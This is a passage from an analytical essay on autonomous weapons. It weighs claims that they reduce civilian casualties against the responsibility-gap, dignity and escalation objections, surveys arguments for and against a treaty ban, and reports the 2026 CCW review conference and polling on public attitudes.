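Another alternative is a robot that does not try to kill. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, Wood grants everything Arkin and others hope for, and adds that robots will aim better than people. He then argues that such robots would rarely need to kill, because they could wound enemy soldiers in the legs, which is usually enough to take them out of the fight. Article 35 of the same Protocol bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering", and Wood thinks a robot designed to kill without need would probably violate it. Where killing is necessary, the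 robot could ask a person first.

In this argument, the weapon's supposed strengths count against making it lethal, which is a fair test of how much its defenders really expect of it. But wounded soldiers can bleed to death or go on shooting, and a robot cut off by jamming cannot get instructions. Wood concedes that if lethal robots fought more effectively, the principle of necessity would not rule them out. His robots would mainly spare combatants, though some civilians mistaken for fighters would also survive.

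The army could also call off or delay the attack. If the launcher has run out of rockets, or the street will be empty by night, the best option may kill no civilians. Sparrow notes that the acceptable level of harm depends partly on what would happen if the army did not attack now and whether it would get another chance. Article 57 also requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. An autonomous weapon has to detect such changes itself if nobody can call it back.

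In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) discusses the hypothesis that precise weapons have made armies reckless, because armies trust these weapons enough to attack in crowded places where they should have held back. If the army would never have sent infantry into the town, the autonomous weapon has added three deaths. Comparing it with the six deaths infantry would have caused would wrongly count three lives saved.

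### Who answers for the mistakes?

Even a weapon that beat every alternative would sometimes kill wrongly. Sparrow argued in 2007 that this could leave a responsibility gap. His example is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, a court could try the pilot for a war crime. Sparrow argues that nobody can fairly take the pilot's place:

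- The designers built the machine to learn and adapt, so they could not predict or control what it did.
- The commander gave it a lawful task, and commanders do not normally answer for a subordinate who disobeys.
- The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each killing, and he concludes that armies may not use autonomous weapons. If he is right, armies may not use them no matter how many lives they would save.

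Simpson and Müller first answer his comparison with child soldiers, who also act with some independence but without full responsibility. They see no gap in responsibility there, because the adults who arm children and send them to fight are responsible for the killings, just as someone who lets a learner drive off alone is responsible for the crash. Releasing a machine that is not competent to fight would be negligent in the same way.

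They then describe how responsibility works for a bridge. Society decides how reliable the bridge must be, which they call the tolerance level, by weighing the cost of making it stronger against the danger of collapse. The engineer has to build to that level, an official has to check the work, and drivers have to obey the weight limit. If a seven-tonne lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tonnes, its driver is to blame. If the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector as well. But if the bridge falls after the kind of rain that comes once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because nobody had a duty to build for it.

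Regulators would set the tolerance level for an autonomous weapon, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapon only in approved conditions. Most wrongful killings would then be the fault of someone who had failed in one of these tasks. Simpson and Müller admit that some might be nobody's fault, for example if the safest possible weapon still attacked one civilian for every hundred combatants. They regard these deaths as tragic but think such deaths do not make the weapon impermissible, provided it meets their two conditions on risk.

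This is a good answer to the claim that any gap in blame rules out a weapon, but it relies on regulators doing their job. People who cross a bridge can usually vote, sue or demand an inquiry, but the civilians near an autonomous weapon are mostly foreigners, and the army may keep its test results secret. Simpson and Müller themselves insist on thorough testing and inspection before any use.

States can also accept responsibility without finding an individual to punish. Leveringhaus points out that the United States paid compensation after Staff Sergeant Robert Bales, acting alone, went on a shooting rampage among Afghan civilians. Filler regards any accountability gap as an institutional choice. The US Navy relieves a captain of command if their ship negligently causes a collision, even if the captain was asleep at the time, and an army could treat the commander of an autonomous weapon the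 same way. Sparrow has also softened his position. In 2016 he acknowledged that his argument was controversial and probably depended on a richer kind of autonomy than some of the weapons then in development would have.

### Killing without a human decision

The dignity objection applies even when someone accepts responsibility for every death. Sparrow bases his version on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's 1972 argument that people must treat one another as persons even in war. For Nagel, whatever one person intentionally does to another must be "aimed at him as a subject", in a way he could recognise. Soldiers can meet this demand when they consider whether the person in front of them is a combatant or a civilian. When an autonomous weapon chooses the target, nobody seems to decide whether that person should live or die.

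Sparrow acknowledges a difficulty with this argument. A machine that is not a moral agent is a tool, so the relationship that matters may be the one between the officer who releases the weapon and the people it kills. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates rarely knows who is there, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. If these weapons are compatible with respect for the enemy, autonomous weapons might be too. Sparrow also notes that the comparison can count against autonomous weapons, since many people already feel uneasy about mines. Leveringhaus compares the machine's choice among several enemy soldiers to a mortar shell fired at their position. In both cases, who dies depends on where each soldier happens to be at the time.

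Sparrow therefore ends up relying on convention, since what counts as respect depends partly on what people take to be respectful. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes the dead person no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses contempt. Sparrow believes most people see sending a robot to kill in a similar way. Simpson and Müller reply that such feelings fade. Shoppers got used to self-checkout machines, and nobody now thinks artillery insults its victims. They may be right about how attitudes will change, but familiarity does not make a practice acceptable, because an army could also get used to mutilating corpses.

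A stronger reply is that if an army respects the objection and gives up the weapon, more civilians will die, while soldiers may still lawfully kill the combatants it was meant to target by other means. A combatant's claim that a human being should make the decision seems weaker than a civilian's claim to stay alive. Someone who believes that dignity can never be traded for lives will reject this comparison, but has to accept the additional civilian deaths.

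Shany and Shereshevsky worry instead that machines would remove a soldier's freedom to show mercy. They recall George Orwell, who declined to shoot an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War because the man was running half-dressed and holding up his trousers. The law allowed Orwell to fire but did not require it. They fear that autonomous weapons would attack every target the law permits. If soldiers would have spared 20 of every 100 lawful targets and machines spared none, deaths among those targets would rise from 80 to 100, even if fewer civilians died.

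Programmers could build in some restraint. Shany mentions rules such as firing only after being fired on, or accepting no civilian casualties, which would be easier to impose on machines because they can take more risk. Such rules would reduce the killing, though programmed restraint is not the free choice that he and Shereshevsky value. Leveringhaus, who also values the human ability to refuse to kill, thinks that saving many more lives could outweigh losing that ability. If these writers are right, there might be a duty to use autonomous weapons if they were much safer, but not if they were only slightly safer.

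### Would there be more wars?

The worry that safe wars are easy to start applies to autonomous weapons as well as drones. Sparrow thinks robotic weapons of all kinds will make war more likely, and Simpson and Müller call the objection serious. Blanchard and Taddeo (2022), in *Autonomous weapon systems and jus ad bellum*, criticise attempts to base this objection on the traditional principles for going to war. One principle requires the harm a war does to be proportionate to the good. They argue that nobody can reliably calculate this for a whole series of future wars, especially since new weapons change what war is like. Another principle requires war to be a last resort. A leader who attacks before trying the alternatives violates this principle whatever weapons the army has, so the fault lies with the leader.

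These criticisms show that the objection fits badly into just war theory, but they do not reduce the danger. Blanchard and Taddeo acknowledge that the feared wars may still happen. A government deciding whether to buy a weapon should consider how its successors are likely to use it, even if those successors would be to blame for misusing it.

It is hard to judge how likely this is because, as Leveringhaus points out, nobody can observe the same history with and without a weapon. We cannot tell, for example, whether the United States and the Soviet Union would have gone to war after 1945 if neither had had nuclear weapons. He finds it more plausible that autonomous weapons would encourage small, covert attacks, such as a stealth aircraft destroying a research facility without public debate. Some additional wars might also be just, for example if a state stopped a massacre it would otherwise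 have ignored.

Autonomous weapons that reduced civilian deaths in each war could still increase the total if they made wars more frequent. Suppose that without them there would be ten wars over some period, each killing 10,000 civilians, for a total of 100,000. If the weapons halved the deaths in each war, 15 comparable wars would kill 75,000 civilians, 20 would kill 100,000 and 25 would kill 125,000. Halving the deaths per war therefore saves lives only if the number of comparable wars less than doubles. If the weapons cut deaths per war by only 10 per cent, an increase of just over 11 per cent in the number of wars would cancel out the reduction.

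Even if total civilian deaths rose, a commander already fighting a just war might have a duty to use a weapon that the government should not have bought.

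## Does the prospect of saving lives count against a ban?

Deciding whether commanders have a duty to use autonomous weapons does not settle whether states should ban them, because a commander's duty concerns a particular attack and a ban covers every army and every future war. States could be right to ban autonomous weapons even if some uses would save lives, since careless or brutal armies would get the same weapons. A ban could also be wrong even if nobody has a duty to use the weapons. Armies may choose among many permissible weapons, and anyone who wants to take one away needs a reason.

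States have faced a similar choice over tear gas, which rarely kills. A soldier could use it instead of bullets against gunmen hiding in a crowd, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 forbids it as a method of warfare. One reason is that troops who see a cloud of gas may assume it is lethal and retaliate with a deadlier weapon. The United States still reserves the right to use tear gas defensively to save lives, for example when an enemy shelters behind civilians. A general ban can therefore be defensible even if some uses of the weapon would save lives, provided that the ban prevents something worse.

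Whether a ban on autonomous weapons would save lives overall depends heavily on who obeys it. Suppose that without a ban, careful armies use the weapons and kill 1,000 fewer civilians than they otherwise would, while other armies use them and kill 3,000 more. If every army obeyed a ban, 2,000 fewer civilians would die than without one. If only the careful armies obeyed, 1,000 more would die.

### The lives a ban might cost

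The US government took the casualty-reduction claim to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In a 2018 paper, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies*, it argued that reducing civilian casualties serves the convention's own purposes. American diplomats have listed five ways in which the technology could help:

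- munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves
- better awareness of where civilians are
- better forecasts of an attack's effects
- faster and more accurate targeting, including automated selection of targets
- less need to fire back at once in self-defence

Most of these benefits, like several of the advantages Arkin claims, do not require a weapon that chooses its own targets. Automatic defences against rockets may give a commander more time, but a treaty could exempt weapons that shoot only at incoming munitions. The benefits are a good reason to use AI to protect civilians, but a much weaker reason to oppose a treaty limited to autonomous weapons.

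The United States objects that a treaty might restrict more than intended. Breaking Defense (2023) reported a fear in Washington that binding rules would hinder legitimate and even life-saving uses in the countries that obeyed them. The State Department said then that it was "not the right time" to negotiate. The American position has changed little. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), the United States again argued in a paper of 4 November 2026 that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the risk to civilians. It said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits and proposed a non-binding text that states could revise as the technology changed.

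Russia also said, in a 2019 paper to the CCW, that highly automated weapons could aim more accurately and hit fewer civilians by mistake. This may still be true of some weapons, but Russia's drone attacks on civilians in Kherson show that a government's making the claim is poor evidence of how that government will fight.

The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made an early scholarly case against a ban in "Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems" (2013). They expected autonomy to increase gradually as people supervised machines less closely, so there would be no clear line at which to ban it. They also doubted that the states of most concern would comply. A ban would then achieve very little while giving up possible reductions in harm to civilians and soldiers. They preferred that states review each weapon under existing law and gradually develop shared standards.

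Their worry about drawing a line is somewhat weaker now that the CCW's group of government experts has agreed on a description of these weapons. The description, agreed in September 2026, excludes cases in which a person chooses the specific target and the time of attack. Checking compliance is still hard, since a software change can make a piloted drone autonomous, and an inspector looking at the aircraft might see no difference.

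Michael Schmitt, a scholar of the law of war and former US Air Force lawyer, replied to *Losing Humanity* in 2013. Like Wood, he distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from weapons that someone might use unlawfully, and he accused Human Rights Watch of confusing the two. He argued that a ban based on guesses about future machines would rule out any uses that might harm civilians less than the alternatives.

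This is a sensible objection to a permanent ban on everything autonomous. But waiting, as Schmitt prefers, also has a drawback, because a ban will become harder as armies come to depend more on these weapons. Arkin's moratorium would at least keep both options open while researchers test the claim.

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist in Australia, puts less weight on the number of lives. In *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022), he examines the main arguments for a ban and finds them insufficient. He had earlier compared autonomous weapons to military dogs, which raise similar questions about reliability, control, accountability and dignity. A dog can attack the wrong person and cannot be held responsible, yet armies manage the danger through training and limits on use. If Baker is right, even a modest prospect of saving lives would outweigh the case for a ban. The comparison works better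 for a single machine near its handler than for thousands of cheap drones, because armies can't quickly produce trained dogs in such numbers.

### Banning some and limiting the rest

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users cannot adequately predict. The treaty would restrict other autonomous weapons, for instance by allowing them to target only military objects, confining their use to a short time and a small area without civilians, and requiring that a person be able to intervene.

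The ICRC has held this view since 2021, for reasons that do not depend on how many people soldiers kill. It reads the laws of war as requiring the people who plan and carry out attacks to judge distinction and proportionality. In its view, they cannot do so if they don't know what will set the weapon off. A commander can know that a weapon causes few deaths on average and still not know that. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software replace a human decision to kill, which is a version of the dignity objection.

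A ban on unpredictable weapons would lead to few deaths, if any, because nobody can be confident that a weapon will kill fewer civilians if they can't predict what it will do. The ICRC's other proposed ban, on targeting people, could lead to more. It would allow something like Harpy, within limits, but would rule out the machines Arkin wants for clearing rooms and countering snipers. If those machines did spare families in the next room, and no piloted robot could do the same, some people would die because of the ban.

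Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, thinks automation could make war more precise and save lives, but he wants people to keep making the decisions that need judgment. In *Army of None* (2018), he describes an incident from his time as an Army Ranger in Afghanistan. A girl of five or six with some goats walked around the sniper team he was with, and they realised that she was reporting their position to Taliban fighters. He writes that the law may have allowed them to shoot her but nobody on the team considered it, whereas a machine built to follow the law to the letter might have fired.

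Scharre also explains the success or failure of past bans by how horrible the weapon seemed, how useful armies thought it was, and how many states had to cooperate. The claim that autonomous weapons reduce casualties affects the first two conditions, since a weapon that people believe is precise will seem less horrible and more useful. This helps explain why the claim matters in diplomacy even though nobody has proved it. Scharre doubts that states would accept a ban on all autonomous weapons, but finds a ban on those that target people easier to imagine, since armies need machine speed to stop missiles but rarely need it against a person on foot.

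He has also warned about the speed of autonomous weapons, most recently in "The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare" (2024). In 2010, trading programs reacting to one another helped to drive American share prices down and back up within about half an hour. Exchanges can halt trading, but no similar authority can halt fighting between opposing armies. Two forces of autonomous weapons might escalate a border clash before either government understood what was happening. Even if each weapon were more careful than a soldier in every attack, it could still help to start a war that killed thousands.

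### A treaty in spite of the claim

AI researchers have mostly argued for a ban on the grounds that the technology would spread. In 2015 thousands of them signed an open letter, organised by the Future of Life Institute, that called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. The signatories accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce casualties for the side that owns them, but also make it easier to go to war. They mainly feared an arms race. Autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials, so the signatories expected them to become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for dictators, warlords and terrorists to buy. They added that AI could make battlefields safer for civilians without new tools for killing.

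Their argument can succeed even if Arkin is right about a well-designed machine in a disciplined army. The war in Ukraine has confirmed the prediction that the weapons would be cheap, though mostly with piloted drones. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites activists who say that drones able to strike independently have appeared in some conflicts, but not yet on a wide scale. Although a treaty could not stop an armed group from loading targeting software onto a commercial drone, it could make well-made autonomous weapons harder to get by limiting what arms companies develop and export.

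Human Rights Watch and the campaign it helped to found, now called Stop Killer Robots, also dispute the claim, but some of their reasons for wanting a treaty would still apply if the weapons performed better. The campaign objects to machines that reduce people to data and then decide whether to kill them. Human Rights Watch has argued that a clear prohibition would work better than leaving each state to judge its own weapons, and that it would create a stigma affecting even states that did not join.

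The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines offers some evidence that the stigma created by a ban can restrain armies. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the legal trade in mines nearly stopped and most countries destroyed their stocks. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty because they feared Russia. A stigma can restrain armies in peacetime but weaken when a country thinks it may have to fight for its survival, which is also when it would be most tempted to use autonomous weapons.

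Both organisations also say that lives will be lost without a treaty. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Each side predicts that fewer civilians will die if governments follow its advice, but nobody has measured this effect or the one Arkin hopes for.

The Holy See, which takes part in the Geneva talks as a party to the CCW, gives the least weight to the number of lives saved. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that "no machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being" and asked them to work towards a ban. His successor, Leo XIV, has criticised leaders who shirk responsibility by delegating life-and-death decisions to machines. For someone who accepts Francis's principle, evidence that autonomous weapons reduce deaths would be a reason to build better warning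 systems and more cautious piloted weapons, but not to let a machine choose to kill.

### How states divided in Geneva

The parties to the CCW held their five-yearly review conference from 16 November 2026 to the early hours of 21 November. Support for a treaty had been growing. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that 42 countries were ready in September 2025 to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and more than 70 were ready a year later. Midway through the conference, the campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The campaign has an interest in a high number, but an Agence France-Presse report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), also said that a majority of states favoured a binding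 agreement, and named the United States and Russia among the reluctant.

A state can back a binding treaty without backing a complete ban. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol, an addition to the convention that binds only the states that join it. Løvold (2026) points out in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their proposal named no specific prohibitions. A state that believed autonomous weapons can reduce casualties could have supported the proposal and then argued for exemptions.

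The main proposals differed in what the group of experts would write and how quickly:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria and six others | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in a conference paper | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
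| Decision of the conference | Instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Decisions under the CCW need consensus, so any one country can block them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), by Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, describes how the text became weaker on the last night of the conference. The proposed protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning the text still provided for negotiating "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three both phrases had gone and the experts were only to "elaborate" an instrument. Løvold says Russia refused the word "negotiate". The conference president, Julien Thöni, confirmed that some countries had objected to it but did not name them.

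According to 日本時事新聞, the final document requires the experts to write an instrument by consensus, without prejudging its nature, and to recommend whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol. The two sides have therefore postponed settling their main disagreement until 2028, when each government will again have a veto. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", while the ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

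The opponents look more isolated in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to urge the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Supporters could now negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as other states did with mines, and Løvold thinks they will have to. Such a treaty might be stronger but would probably lack several of the countries most able to build the weapons. It would come closer to the case in which only the careful armies obey, unless stigma and export controls restrained the others.

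### What the public thinks

Public opinion has some legal relevance. Under the Martens Clause, which has appeared in treaties on the laws of war since 1899, people remain protected by the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" when no specific rule applies. Campaigners cite polls as evidence that autonomous weapons offend that conscience.

Ipsos ran one such poll for the campaign in 28 countries in the winter of 2020 to 2021. Of about 19,000 adults, 61 per cent opposed the use of these weapons and 21 per cent supported it. About two thirds of the opponents said that letting machines kill would cross a moral line. This suggests that evidence of fewer casualties would not change most opponents' minds, though the poll did not ask them to suppose that the machine made fewer mistakes than a soldier, and people are not always good at predicting what would change their minds.

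Survey experiments can test this by giving different groups different descriptions of the same weapon. The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two with Americans for "Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate" (2016). Respondents were much more willing to use autonomous weapons when this would protect American troops. They were also more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Horowitz concluded that earlier polls had measured opposition to the weapons without giving respondents this kind of context. His result is closer to Strawser's concern than to Arkin's, since the lives to be saved were those of the respondents' own soldiers.

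In "Algorithmic Aversion?" (*Security Studies*), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka report an experiment, also with Americans, in which attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether respondents believed the weapons were more or less prone to error than those with a human operator. The researchers found limited evidence that concern for dignity drove opposition. Many people may therefore oppose autonomous weapons partly because they expect them to kill the wrong people, and good evidence to the contrary could weaken support for a ban.

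Neither experiment shows what the public conscience of the world requires, because Americans are much more likely to have a relative in an army that uses autonomous weapons than to live in a town where such a weapon is searching for targets.
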